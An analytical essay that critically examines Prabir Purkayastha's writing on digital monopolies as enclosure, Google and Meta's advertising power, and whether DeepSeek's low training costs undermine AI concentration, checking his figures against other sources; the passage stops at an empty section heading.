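# Prabir Purkayastha's critique of Big Tech monopolies and the concentration of AI

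## Purkayastha's account of digital monopoly as enclosure

Prabir Purkayastha is an Indian engineer, activist and journalist who writes from a Marxist position about technology and the companies that control it. According to the publisher's biography for his 2023 book *Knowledge as Commons*, he has worked in the power, telecom and software industries and helped found the Delhi Science Forum, a group within India's people's science movement. In 2009 he founded NewsClick, a Delhi news site focused on progressive movements, and he is still its editor-in-chief. He also belongs to the free software movement, whose members write programs that anyone may run, study, change and share. In 2019 he was co-convenor of the Just Net Coalition, an international network that campaigns on internet governance. *Knowledge as Commons* collects eleven essays on science, patents and Indian industry.

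Delhi police arrested Purkayastha in October 2023 under an anti-terror law, accusing NewsClick of taking money to spread pro-China propaganda, an allegation he called "bogus" in court (OCCRP, *India Crackdown on Media Criticized by Press Freedom Advocates*, 2023). The Supreme Court held the arrest invalid in May 2024 because the police had not told him the grounds for it, but did not examine the merits of the case (JURIST, *India Supreme Court orders immediate release of journalist*, 2024). In February 2026 the Enforcement Directorate, India's agency for financial crime, imposed penalties of 1.84 billion rupees for breaches of foreign exchange law, including 640 million on Purkayastha personally (ThePrint, *ED slaps Rs 184-cr FEMA penalty against NewsClick, promoter Prabir Purkayastha*, 2026). The Delhi High Court quashed a separate money-laundering case in May 2026, and the agency's appeal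 returns to the Supreme Court on 14 December (Prokerala, *SC issues notice to NewsClick, Prabir Purkayastha on ED plea*, 2026).

Purkayastha uses *monopoly* broadly, for a firm so dominant in a market that others must deal with it on its terms; competition law applies narrower tests. Many of these firms run a *platform*, a digital service on which other people meet, trade or publish under rules that the owner sets. Platforms often grow through a *network effect*, in which a marketplace or social network becomes more useful to each person as more people join, making it hard to choose a smaller rival. A *commons* is a resource that people hold and use jointly and that nobody may own exclusively, such as a village pasture. *Enclosure* originally meant the conversion of English common land into private estates. *Mining the commons*, a 2026 article about Wikipedia and AI companies, describes it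 as the process by which "a shared resource is fenced off for private gain". James Boyle and others applied the word to patents and copyright. Purkayastha extends it to personal data, cars and spare rooms, and also uses it for things that nobody shared but that were outside the market.

### Against "data is the new oil"

The theory appears most fully in *Global Capital, Digital Monopolies and New Forms of Enclosure* (2019), which Purkayastha wrote for *People's Democracy*, the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist). He begins by noting that digital companies had overtaken the oil, car and finance giants in size in just two decades. The usual explanation was that data is the new oil.

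In another 2019 essay, NewsClick's *The Discontents of the Data Universe*, Purkayastha recounts with some scorn that the World Economic Forum called data a new "asset class" in 2011 and was calling it "super oil" by 2019. Critics of the industry, among whom he counts the left and himself, tended to accept the comparison and deplore the result. He objects that personal data may account for Google and Facebook, but it does not explain why the older companies Apple, Microsoft and Amazon kept growing, or why Uber and Airbnb rose. Microsoft sells software, Apple sells phones, and Uber takes a cut of fares.

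This counterexample is sound, but it only disproves the claim that personal data explains every digital monopoly. Amazon and Uber could hardly operate without their records of purchases and journeys. In the NewsClick essay, Purkayastha himself calls the collection and processing of raw data the key element in the growth of digital monopolies. He adds that data matters to platforms such as Uber, "but not in the way people think".

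His alternative relies partly on two technical trends. Processors double in speed roughly every 18 months, and the connectivity of devices doubles a little more slowly. (Purkayastha calls these power laws, but growth that doubles at fixed intervals is exponential.) While both trends last, he expects digital firms to keep moving into new industries, and he wonders whether carmakers will end up as hired assemblers for whoever owns the maps and the driving software. But thousands of firms have access to cheap processors and fast connections, so these trends cannot explain why a handful win. Purkayastha explains their success through property, proposing that each generation of digital companies grew by enclosing something different.

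### Microsoft, Apple and the price of an iPhone

Microsoft and Apple, the oldest companies on Purkayastha's list, enclosed knowledge. IBM, which dominated the mainframe era, had treated hardware as the valuable product and bundled software with it. The personal computer created a separate market for software. Microsoft supplied the operating system, first DOS and then Windows, and used that position to build a second monopoly over the word processors, spreadsheets and databases that ran on it. Copyright protected the code, and patents protected hardware and designs. Purkayastha sees this as a familiar kind of monopoly, like those held by Disney or a drug company. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, which obliges member states to enforce patents and copyright, has since strengthened it.

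Apple is his main example, because it sells phones and computers without owning a factory. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, assembles the iPhone. In the *People's Democracy* essay, Purkayastha writes that Foxconn receives about $8.5 of a total factory cost of $237.5 (3.6 per cent). On this reading, the owner of the designs prospers while the firm that has to build plants, carry stock and pay wages gets very little.

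The figures need a correction, which strengthens his argument. They match an analysis of the iPhone 7 in The Conversation's *The guts of an Apple iPhone show exactly what Trump gets wrong*. There, $8.46 is everything earned in China, including assembly labour and a battery from a Chinese supplier, not Foxconn's income. The factory cost of $237.45 covers only parts and assembly, so it excludes Apple's gain. The same analysis puts Apple's gross profit at about $283 on a phone that sold for $649, or about $33 for every dollar earned in China. *Misrepresentations About International Trade* (Contractor, 2025) estimates the assembler's fee separately for an iPhone 16 Pro, at $14 out of $563.73, or 2.5 per cent.

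So assembly is a weak position in the supply chain, but the iPhone figures don't show whether patents and copyright made it weak. Most of the factory cost, about $229, went to companies outside China that supply screens, chips and other parts. American and Japanese suppliers took roughly $68 each and Taiwanese ones about $48. Many of these suppliers are manufacturers too, so the assembler may be weak because other firms can do the same job, not because it owns factories instead of ideas.

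Some of Apple's profit is surely *rent*, the term economists and Marxists both use for income from controlling access to something others need rather than from producing it. But Contractor points out that the gross margin also pays researchers, designers, marketers and managers, whose work goes into the phone as much as the assembler's does. To separate rent from the pay for this work, one would have to estimate what an iPhone would sell for if anyone could legally copy it. Purkayastha does not attempt this calculation, and I doubt the public data would support it.

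The word monopoly poses a further difficulty, because a patent or copyright gives its owner the sole right to a particular thing, but power over a market only when buyers have no good substitute. A patient may have no alternative to a drug, but a phone buyer can choose Samsung over Apple, and by Purkayastha's own account Apple's operating system ran a distant second to Google's Android. Microsoft fits the theory better, since a business with years of Windows software could not easily switch to another system.

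### Users, drivers and shopkeepers

Google and Facebook enclosed data about their users. They sort users into groups that advertisers want to reach, then sell access to those groups, which turns them into what the media theorist Dallas Smythe called an audience commodity. Purkayastha argues that collecting and processing personal data made it a commodity for the first time.

Uber and Airbnb relied on cars and houses that already had private owners. Drawing on the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, Purkayastha describes how venture capital, which had earlier helped Google, Amazon and Facebook, now financed platforms that could take over the informal economy, the large part of work done outside regular employment. These owners think of themselves as independent contractors, but Purkayastha calls them "glorified serfs".

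Amazon started as the online equivalent of a supermarket chain, with its own warehouses, and then began selling goods that stayed in the warehouses of producers and distributors. Purkayastha suggests that this can be seen as the enclosure of other people's shops and warehouses. He suggests that Amazon can also be seen as a "double-sided" monopoly, which dominates both its customers and the suppliers who need them, and makes monopoly profits from both. He attributes this to economies of scale and cites Walmart as the precedent.

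I think the second description is better, and it does not require enclosure. Walmart could squeeze its suppliers because it was too large a customer to lose, without enclosing anything they had held in common. Amazon combines Walmart's scale with a network effect, since sellers go where the buyers are and buyers go where there is more choice. Purkayastha leaves this effect out of the 2019 essay. Of search engines, for example, he writes only that there were many and that Google "won the race". Enclosure may describe what a winner owns, but it does little to explain why there was only one winner.

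### One mechanism or several

A driver who joins Uber does not lose a commons in the strict sense. The driver still owns the car but gives up the power to set fares and deal directly with passengers. The closest thing to a commons here is the street, where drivers and passengers could find each other without paying a third party. Uber did not enclose the street, since anyone may still hail a cab there. Network effects, rather than enclosure, make it a worse place to find one as passengers and drivers move to the app.

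The term "enclosure" is easier to justify by what enclosure did to the villagers than by what it did to the land. People who lost the use of the pasture had to look for wages, and Purkayastha's stress on "a new form of casual labour" corresponds to this change. The parallel is imperfect, because the villager lost the means of making a living, whereas the driver keeps the car, along with the repair bills and the loan.

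The enclosure metaphor fits knowledge much more closely, especially knowledge that the public has paid for. This is the theme of the opening essays in the 2023 book. *Keeping the Global Struggle Alive for Freeing Up the Commons*, a sympathetic review in The Wire, highlights that knowledge, unlike grazing land, does not run out when people share it, so restricting access cannot serve to prevent overuse. The main example is the Bayh-Dole Act, an American law that lets companies and individuals patent inventions from federally funded research. The public pays for the research and then pays again at the pharmacy for the drug a company has patented. In a more critical review, *The Dilemmas of the Scientific Left*, Flores finds the book most enlightening on this point.

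Flores also thinks that Purkayastha believes in a golden age of public science after the Second World War that never quite existed. This is a problem for a theory of enclosure, which depends on an earlier period when knowledge was held in common. Kevin Crane, reviewing the book for the British socialist site Counterfire, finds another complication in Purkayastha's own history of patents. Before patents, inventors often kept their methods secret and sometimes took them to the grave. Patents rewarded them for publishing, so a patent could add to the commons. Purkayastha complains that the system has worsened since universities began passing publicly funded inventions to businesses. None of this applies neatly to Microsoft, whose own programmers wrote much of the code it sold. The 2019 essay does not identify which common knowledge the company took.

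User data falls somewhere between knowledge and cars. A person whose searches Google records still has everything they had before. But Google can keep rivals and the public from using the pooled record of everybody's searches, which holds most of the value.

The word "enclosure" therefore covers several different operations. A patent forbids copying, an advertising business puts a price on something that had none, and a marketplace owner charges people to reach each other. Purkayastha applies the word inconsistently. In *People's Democracy* he proposes to see digital monopolies "as operating on different forms of enclosures". ALAI's *Global capital, digital monopolies and new forms of enclosure* (2019), a revised version that appeared eight days later in a Latin American magazine, proposes in the matching sentence only to see "what is new in their operations", and now describes Google and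 Facebook as having "a fairly straightforward media model". The NewsClick essay groups Uber and Airbnb with Amazon as two-sided monopolies and does not mention enclosing anyone's property.

The revised version also seems to me to contain a better common term, "rent". Purkayastha argues there that companies will take any route to monopoly that is open to them, and that they draw surplus from their own workers and also "as monopoly rent from others". Surplus, in Marxist economics, is the value that production yields beyond what the workers are paid. "Rent" describes Apple's hold over its designs and Uber's hold over its passengers equally well, without the need to identify a commons that was lost. Its drawback is political, because it does not imply, as "enclosure" does, that someone took a thing and could be made to give it back.

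### Wu, Zuboff and "rogue capitalism"

Purkayastha's remark about rent comes in a sentence arguing against the belief that digital monopolies rest on "a different model of capitalism". In the NewsClick essay, he names two writers who, he thinks, treat these monopolies as a deviation. One is Tim Wu, the law professor who coined the term net neutrality. In Purkayastha's summary, Wu's book *The Attention Merchants* argues that "attention capital" drives the digital economy, so whoever controls people's attention controls the economy. The other is Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff argues that companies collect far more data about people's behaviour than they need to improve their services. They use this extra data, the "behavioural surplus", to predict and modify what people do, and they grow rich by selling the predictions.

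Purkayastha grants that both are partly right, but objects that they see "a form of rogue capitalism", do not look beyond private property (Wu would break the companies up), and do not explain why digital monopolies have grown faster than any before them. He treats Google and Facebook as one episode in a longer and fairly ordinary history. It began in the late 1970s, when patents, copyrights and other intangible assets started to make up a growing share of capital, which until then had been largely machinery and factories. The explosion of data came next, followed by two-sided platforms.

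Zuboff's own words support this description, because they assume a healthy capitalism that something attacked. In *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff writes that capitalism "has been hijacked" by a surveillance project that subverts its "normal" evolution, and a later article (Zuboff 2019) compares the new order to "an invasive species with no natural predators". But the 2019 article also weakens the charge that the theory covers only a part of the digital economy. In it, Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalism began at Google but has spread to every economic sector. The theory therefore also covers Amazon's purchase records and Uber's journey records, though it explains less about Apple's margin or Windows.

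Purkayastha's position is closer to Wu's than he suggests. If Google and Facebook run "a fairly straightforward media model", selling audiences the way newspapers and broadcasters did, attention is a reasonable name for what they sell.

Zuboff and Purkayastha differ in practice over what would happen if the surveillance stopped. Zuboff's account of a hijacking implies that a ban on harvesting behavioural data should return markets to something like their earlier course. Purkayastha would expect the monopolies to survive on patents, software and control of the marketplace. His precedents (Disney, the drug companies, Walmart) show that each of these sources of power is older than the internet, but they do not show that watching billions of people adds little to them. Microsoft is his strongest case, since it dominated personal computers before Google existed. Google and Facebook are much harder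 to interpret, because their market power and their surveillance grew at the same time.

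## How Google and Facebook earn money and keep rivals out

Purkayastha (2022), in *Media in the Digital Age*, treats Google and Facebook as media companies that depend on advertising for their income. They grew by collecting data about their users, but he does not think data is what they sell. In 2021 advertising brought in 81 per cent of Google's $258 billion in revenue and 97.4 per cent of the $118 billion at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

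### What the advertiser buys

A newspaper pays for journalists and printing presses, and a television station pays for programmes and transmitters. Google and Facebook at first paid for neither content nor delivery. Their users wrote the posts and web pages, telecom companies carried them, and the two companies built tools for finding or posting the material. These users include newspapers and shops whose pages Google searches, and which hope to earn money from their visitors. They have much more to lose than someone who posts holiday photographs when Google answers a question without sending the reader to their sites.

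The platform sells its users, who are the product Smythe called the "audience commodity". He argued in 1977 that a station's programmes are only a "free lunch" that brings the audience in.

Data makes an audience more valuable to advertisers. A television station knew from its ratings how many people watched a programme but not who they were, so an advertiser paid to reach everybody and hoped that some would buy. Google can show camera advertisements for weeks to a person who has searched for a video camera. Purkayastha distinguishes this from what data brokers do. They are much smaller companies that sell the data itself, such as phone numbers or financial records. So Google and Facebook have good reason to keep their data to themselves, since an advertiser with a copy could try to reach the same people elsewhere for less.

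Purkayastha assumes that large companies prefer to compete through advertising rather than price, as Coca-Cola and Pepsi did, because a price war shrinks their total surplus while advertising only redistributes it among them. He also assumes that advertising income comes out of the surplus that other companies' production has already yielded and adds nothing to the total. He gives the example of a single company that owns every cinema or television channel in a country. Producers of goods could not reach their customers without it, so the owner could charge them more and take a larger part of their surplus as rent.

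WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts global advertising revenue at its highest share of GDP since 1999. Rising rents would produce this increase, but so would more effective advertisements, which is WPP Media's explanation. The way to tell them apart is to check whether the price of advertising has risen faster than the sales it brings in. Purkayastha does not make this comparison, so his account of rent is plausible but untested.

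### Do users work for Facebook?

Smythe also believed that audiences do marketing work for the producers when they watch advertisements, and that they receive programmes in return but no wage. Purkayastha adopts the idea of the audience as a commodity but does not discuss this second claim, which other Marxists consider the important one.

Fuchs (2012), in *Dallas Smythe Today*, applies Smythe's theory of the audience commodity to the internet. He argues that people who post, browse and click produce a data commodity, which Facebook sells to advertisers along with advertising space. Marx measured exploitation by dividing surplus value by wages (e = s/v). Facebook's users receive no wages, so v is zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and Fuchs calls them "infinitely exploited". Users spent 10.5 billion minutes a day on Facebook in January 2011. At that rate, they would spend about 64 billion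 hours a year, equal to the working time of 35 million full-time employees.

Fuchs also tries counting Facebook's spending on the site as a wage in kind, and calculates a rate of exploitation of 111 per cent. Fuchs defines the rate as profit divided by costs, but gets this figure by dividing the costs ($1.955 billion) by the profit ($1.756 billion). The correct result is about 90 per cent.

According to Sørensen's *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni objected that Facebook's profit was only about $0.70 per user per year. Fuchs replied that value, which Marxists measure in labour time, need not match prices. This reply is orthodox Marxism, but it makes it hard to imagine a financial result that would count against the theory. Edward Comor objected more broadly that if exploitation is everywhere, the concept no longer distinguishes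 anything.

Purkayastha's position resembles Michael Lebowitz's 1986 objection to Smythe. Lebowitz argued that media companies compete for the spending of industrial companies, so media profits are a share of industrial surplus. Fuchs calls this dogmatic, because Lebowitz presents one reading of Marx as the only possible one. Fuchs also objects that a theory in which only wage workers are exploited would leave out slaves and people who do housework. That is a serious reply to Lebowitz, but it does not show that scrolling through Facebook is work. Sørensen argues against the rent explanation but reports that recent scholarship has largely moved towards it.

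The dispute matters politically because it determines who has a claim on the money. Fuchs, in *Digital Labour*, places Facebook's users in the "revolutionary class", alongside the workers who assemble phones in China and the miners who dig minerals in the Congo. If Purkayastha is right, the surplus comes from workers at the companies that advertise, and a Facebook user who demanded a wage would be asking for a share of that surplus. Rigi (2012), in *From Whom Does Facebook Extract Exchange Value?*, similarly concludes that co-operatives running their own versions of Facebook and Google and selling advertising would merely collect the rent in Facebook's place.

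The rent theory also has the awkward consequence that the first victims of an advertising monopoly are advertisers, such as Coca-Cola, and that users have no claim to unpaid wages. The users' complaint must concern something else, such as privacy or their dependence on one company.

### Why an early lead lasted

Purkayastha attributes the success of both companies to first-mover advantage, although by his own account neither was first. Other search engines existed before Google, which won perhaps because its results were better and less biased, or possibly through "dumb luck". Facebook was not the first social network either, but it "scaled better initially". Their advantage is better described as an early lead in size. It is harder to explain why nobody overtook them.

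The network effect explains much of how a social network keeps rivals out. In an illustration that is not Purkayastha's, n users form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 users make 45 pairs and 100 users make 4,950, which is 110 times as many possible connections for ten times the users.

This count exaggerates the advantage, because people want to reach their own friends, not everyone. A group of friends could move to a new network together and lose little, but it is hard to get them all to move at once, and anyone who moves alone leaves the others behind. Facebook adds to the difficulty by running what Purkayastha calls a "walled garden", which Google's search engine is not allowed to index. TikTok got around the problem by showing people videos from strangers, so a newcomer needs no friends there.

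Search works differently, since a person looking for a recipe does not care who else is searching. Google's advantage comes indirectly, through websites and data. Purkayastha writes in Public Seminar (2020) that 70 per cent of the visits websites receive from other sites come from Google's properties. Site owners therefore arrange their pages to suit Google and have little reason to do the same for a small rival. He also quotes Britain's competition regulator, which named network effects, economies of scale and "unmatchable access to user data" as reasons rivals could no longer compete on equal terms.

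Purkayastha partly concedes that Google won on quality. People who dislike it can usually switch to another search engine in seconds, so Google cannot rely on users' friends to keep them there, as Facebook can, and instead relies partly on being the default search engine.

Google pays Apple to make it the default search engine on iPhones. Public Seminar puts the payment at $8 billion to $12 billion a year, nearly 20 per cent of Apple's annual profits. An earlier version of the article, *Google under Fire in the US For Monopoly Behaviour* (Purkayastha, 2020), puts it at more than $10 billion. The payments support Purkayastha's case, because Google would have little reason to spend so much if nearly everyone would choose it anyway. But Apple might be able to charge a high price even if most users would switch back to Google, by threatening to offer the position to a competitor. The size of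 the payment therefore doesn't show how much of Google's success is due to its quality. A better test would be to remove the default and count how many people return.

Payments to be the default search engine make it harder for rivals to enter the market. A company that earns more from each search can bid more for the default position, which brings it more searches and more advertising income for the next bid. A rival with a slightly better search engine but few advertisers could not match the offer.

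Android gives Google a similar position on most other phones. The operating system is open source, so a manufacturer could use the code without Google, but Purkayastha argues that most accept Google's conditions and add-ons because Google controls distribution. Huawei's case shows what a manufacturer would face if it refused. After American sanctions cut the Chinese company off from Google's Play Store, it had to develop its own operating system and apps. Although Huawei did not choose to leave, its experience suggests that manufacturers depend on Google more for the store, with the apps that people already use, than for the code. Regulators in India and Europe have penalised Google over Android.

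### Searches that end without a click

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, said in 2004 that Google wanted to get people out of Google and to the right place as fast as possible. Purkayastha argues that the company now does the opposite. He relies on Rand Fishkin, an expert on search rankings, who counts *zero-click searches*, in which the user follows no link. Purkayastha's 2020 article puts their share at about 51 per cent on desktop computers, and his 2022 essay puts it at two-thirds of all searches and four in five on mobile phones. Google displays the answer on its own results page, and many of the remaining clicks lead to YouTube, Google Maps or another Google site.

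The publisher who supplied the answer then loses a reader and the advertising income from that reader. A specialised site could also lose the chance to become a place where people start their searches. It can hardly leave Google in protest, because it would lose its remaining visitors too.

Purkayastha overstates the point when he writes that zero-click searches are "why Google has a monopoly over internet searches". Google was already dominant when it began answering so many questions itself, and many people like getting an answer without opening another page. Zero-click searches also include some that never threatened anyone's income, such as checking a spelling or retyping a query. The harm comes from the smaller number of searches where Google uses a publisher's work to answer the question and the reader doesn't visit the publisher's site.

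All of Fishkin's figures here date from 2020 or earlier, before search engines began to write answers with AI. An AI answer takes the old practice further, because it can combine several pages into one text and leave less reason to open any of them. This probably increases zero-click searches, but Fishkin's figures are too old to confirm it. The advertising data provide only indirect evidence. Revenue at Google's Display Network, which places advertisements on other people's websites, was heading for a third consecutive annual fall in 2025, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2025). Fewer visits to those websites could explain the decline, but so could advertisers moving their money to social media.

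AI may also weaken Google, since people can ask another company's chatbot a question without seeing a Google page. So far this has moved little advertising money. WPP Media expects advertising in generative search, where AI writes the answer, to reach $5.1 billion in 2026 and more than $100 billion by 2030, according to exchange4media's *Global ad revenue to grow 8.9% by end of 2026* (2026). In the same forecast, all search advertising makes up 21.8 per cent of a $1.3 trillion market, so generative search accounts for less than 2 per cent of search advertising at present. Google could keep most of its search advertising income even if publishers lost many of their readers.

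### Marketplace, broker and seller

Google also earns money from advertising on sites that it does not own. When a reader opens a news page, software acting for the publisher offers the advertising space for sale, software acting for advertisers bids for it, and an exchange runs the auction before the page loads. Purkayastha quotes the competition scholar Dina Srinivasan, who points out that Google operates the leading exchange and the leading intermediaries for both buyers and sellers. Google also sells advertising space of its own, on its search pages and on YouTube, so it competes with the publishers it represents.

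Purkayastha calls this a two-sided monopoly, a term he also uses for Amazon. A publisher that suspects Google's fees are too high cannot easily sell its ad space elsewhere, because the advertisers are on Google's exchange. The advertisers stay because the publishers are there, so a rival exchange would have to attract both groups at once.

He concludes that the market is "heavily rigged". The market's structure gives Google the opportunity and a motive to favour itself, but does not prove that it has done so. That would take evidence in court of how Google ran the auctions.

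The structure makes Google's payments hard to check. YouTube says that it shares 55 per cent of its advertising revenue with video creators, but Purkayastha objects that it does not disclose how much goes to Google's other intermediaries. In a hypothetical case where an advertiser pays $100 and these intermediaries keep $20, the creator would get 55 per cent of the remaining $80, or $44, and Google would keep $56.

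### How much of the market they hold

Purkayastha's figures for Google and Facebook's market share are inconsistent. In Public Seminar he gives Google just over 30 per cent of the world's digital advertising revenue, or $103.73 billion in 2019, and Facebook just over 20 per cent. In the 2022 essay he gives the two companies "more than 90%" and, a few pages later in a passage about 2017, about 70 per cent.

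Purkayastha gives no source for his claim that Google and Facebook have 90 per cent of digital advertising. Just before making it, he sets aside protected markets such as China, Russia and Iran. Leaving them out of the 90 per cent figure too would hardly explain the difference between it and a share of about half the world total. Both shares could be right only if the excluded countries accounted for more than two-fifths of all digital advertising.

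Recent figures are much closer to those in the 2020 article. Emarketer's *Meta to Surpass Google in Digital Ad Revenues for First Time Ever* (2026) forecasts that Meta will earn $243.46 billion from advertising in 2026 and Google $239.54 billion, together 53.2 per cent of digital advertising worldwide. Amazon brings the total to 62.3 per cent. TikTok is still much smaller. Digiday reports a forecast that it will earn $45.2 billion from advertising in 2027, which would be less than 5 per cent of digital advertising if the market keeps growing after 2026.

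The companies look more dominant within particular kinds of advertising. MediaNews4U (2025) gives figures for search, social media and retail media (advertising sold by online shops).

| Company | Share of all digital advertising, 2026 (Emarketer) | Share of its main segment, 2025 (MediaNews4U) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 26.8% | 60.1% of social media |
| Google | 26.4% | 86% of search |
| Amazon | 9.0% | about 35% of retail media |
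| TikTok | under 5% (rough estimate for 2027) | 11.7% of social media (forecast for 2027) |

Rijo (2026) reports in *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* that these segments take 66.4 per cent of all advertising spending, online and offline.

Purkayastha imagines an owner of every television channel, who could charge producers rent because they had no other way to reach their customers. Google comes close to this position with 86 per cent of search advertising, but a person searching for a camera on Google may also use Instagram, Amazon and TikTok. Google can charge much more than those platforms if the best time to reach a buyer is during the search, but not if their advertisements sell as many cameras. This probably varies by product, and a plumber whose customers search only when a pipe has burst is in a weaker position than Coca-Cola.

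Advertisers do move their money, and Google's share of it has fallen since 2021. Emarketer expects Meta's advertising revenue to grow twice as fast as Google's in 2026. But the gains are going mainly to other very large companies. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) counts more Chinese than American companies among the world's ten largest sellers of advertising. Those Chinese companies grew up in a country where Google has had virtually no search business since 2010. This fits Purkayastha's view that newcomers struggle where Google and Facebook are already established, although TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has since won a large audience abroad.

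A company can be unavoidable without holding 90 per cent of the market. Max Willens, an analyst at Emarketer, says most advertisers decide only how much to spend on Meta's apps, not whether to advertise there. Meta and Google can each have that kind of power over a small business with little more than a quarter of digital advertising.

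## Whether AI concentrates power in a few firms

When Purkayastha wrote about AI years before ChatGPT, he was concerned more with its effects on the people it was used to judge than with who owned it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to Our Humanity* (2017), he thinks the real danger is that algorithms already decide who gets a job or a college place and how long a convicted person's sentence should be. He considers this danger more banal than the one Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about, that intelligent machines could end the human race.

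A bank can use software to turn a loan applicant's card payments, withdrawals and transfers into a single credit score. The applicant cannot control or appeal the score. The algorithm's owner guards it as intellectual property, and sometimes even the people who wrote it cannot explain a particular result.

His most telling example is American car insurance, where a researcher found that poor drivers with no drink-driving offences paid higher premiums than richer drivers who had them. This makes sense as a way of making money, since poorer customers were less able to shop around, but not as a forecast of accidents. Scores can also discriminate without anyone intending it. A tool that American courts used to predict reoffending left out race but included data on addresses, education, income and family members, which together acted as a substitute for race.

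Lenders don't need a monopoly to use secret and biased scores. A thousand small lenders could each use one, so Purkayastha asks for audits and social regulation and does not propose breaking up any companies. Concentration would make the problem worse if all the lenders bought the same score, because an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by the rest. He did not make that argument in 2017. He took up the question of who can afford to build AI in 2025, after a Chinese company surprised investors.

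### The DeepSeek argument

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Training them takes processing power, or *compute*, most of which comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI companies use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an Indian audience that it was "totally hopeless" for a small team with little money to compete with the big American companies in building such models. Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder of Infosys, advised India to use other people's models rather than build its own.

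Purkayastha (2025), in *DeepSeek's Deep Shock to the US AI Behemoths*, argues that DeepSeek proved Altman wrong. By his account, the little-known Chinese company matched the best American models in two months for under $6 million, using Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China to comply with American export restrictions. DeepSeek also made its models *open-weight*, publishing the trained parameters so that others could run and adapt them. He concludes that "the race is not necessarily won by the biggest".

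He concludes from this that Nvidia's share price was due for a major correction, that many more companies would enter the race, and that technology sanctions would fail against China as they had against India's nuclear and space programmes. He also asks whether the industry still needed the huge data centres it was planning.

### What $5.576 million paid for

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), according to which training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. With 2,048 chips running at once, the training would take 57 days, so Purkayastha's two months are about right.

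Much of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), because it sends each token to just a few specialised parts of the network. The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, and they arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data. This overlap was particularly useful on the H800, whose main weakness was slow connections between chips.

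Outsiders can check the number of hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that such a model should need about 2.5 million hours, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. This makes DeepSeek's figure credible, but it also means that its model still followed the usual relation between size and training compute.

DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of owning a laboratory. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the group had spent $1.63 billion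 on GPU servers, about 290 times the cost of the final run. That estimate relies on anonymous sources, and servers last for years and train many models. Even so, a newcomer with $6 million could not have done what DeepSeek did.

Purkayastha puts DeepSeek's costs at 3 to 5 per cent of what its American competitors spent. A comparison of final training runs gives a smaller saving. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek trained V3 with 9 per cent as many GPU hours, on weaker chips.

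Purkayastha places the important advance in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This is another mismatch in the essay, because the $5.576 million is for V3, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was R1.

### Nvidia, sanctions and data centres

Purkayastha writes that Nvidia lost "nearly $600 million in one day". The loss was about $600 billion, or nearly 17 per cent, which implies that Nvidia's value fell from about $3.5 trillion to about $2.9 trillion. That was still more than the $1.2 trillion it was worth in September 2023, according to Purkayastha's *The China-US chip wars*.

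The correction he expected did not last. CSIS found within weeks that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered. In June 2026 the economist C.P. Chandrasekhar, in *The Mega AI bubble*, put the company's value at 20 times its annual revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect demand for its chips to keep growing.

Purkayastha later gave a good explanation of why Nvidia is hard to displace, though he did not connect it to his failed prediction. In *Unlocking New Frontiers of Value* (2026), a book review, he describes CUDA, the software programmers use to run general calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. He calls the arrangement a "two-sided monopoly" because anyone who wants the chips' performance needs CUDA, and anyone who has written programs in CUDA needs the chips. This is closer to Microsoft's hold over businesses with years of Windows software than to Amazon's position between buyers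 and sellers. DeepSeek did not weaken Nvidia's monopoly, since it also trained its models on Nvidia chips.

Purkayastha's earlier position on sanctions was more defensible than his later one. In *Does the U.S. Chip Ban on China Amount to a Declaration* (2022), he wrote that sanctions could at best slow China down. In 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, he concluded that denying technology does not work, at least "not for large economies and not forever". By 2025 he had dropped that qualification.

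DeepSeek is weak evidence for the unqualified claim, because the first American controls, from October 2022, restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia reduced the connection speed and legally kept selling China chips nearly as good as the originals. The United States closed this loophole a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of these chips. DeepSeek therefore trained V3 on hardware that the sanctions had failed to block. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His comment suggests that the sanctions did hurt, which counts against the argument that compute matters less than people thought.

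Data-centre construction has gone the opposite way from what Purkayastha hoped. In February 2026, NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* put the expected investment of American tech giants at more than $630 billion. Purkayastha also hoped that cheaper training would spare the climate. Rahman's *Is Another AI Possible* (2025) reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta had already used 60 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022–23, more than Jordan, Iceland and Ghana combined.

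The companies responded to greater efficiency by spending more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, explained that a more intelligent system is so valuable that developers put all the money they save into training a better one. Cheaper AI also attracts more users, and every answer takes some compute. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption. Still, Purkayastha asked whether anyone needs these data centres, and companies building them doesn't prove that anyone does.

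### Who can enter the race

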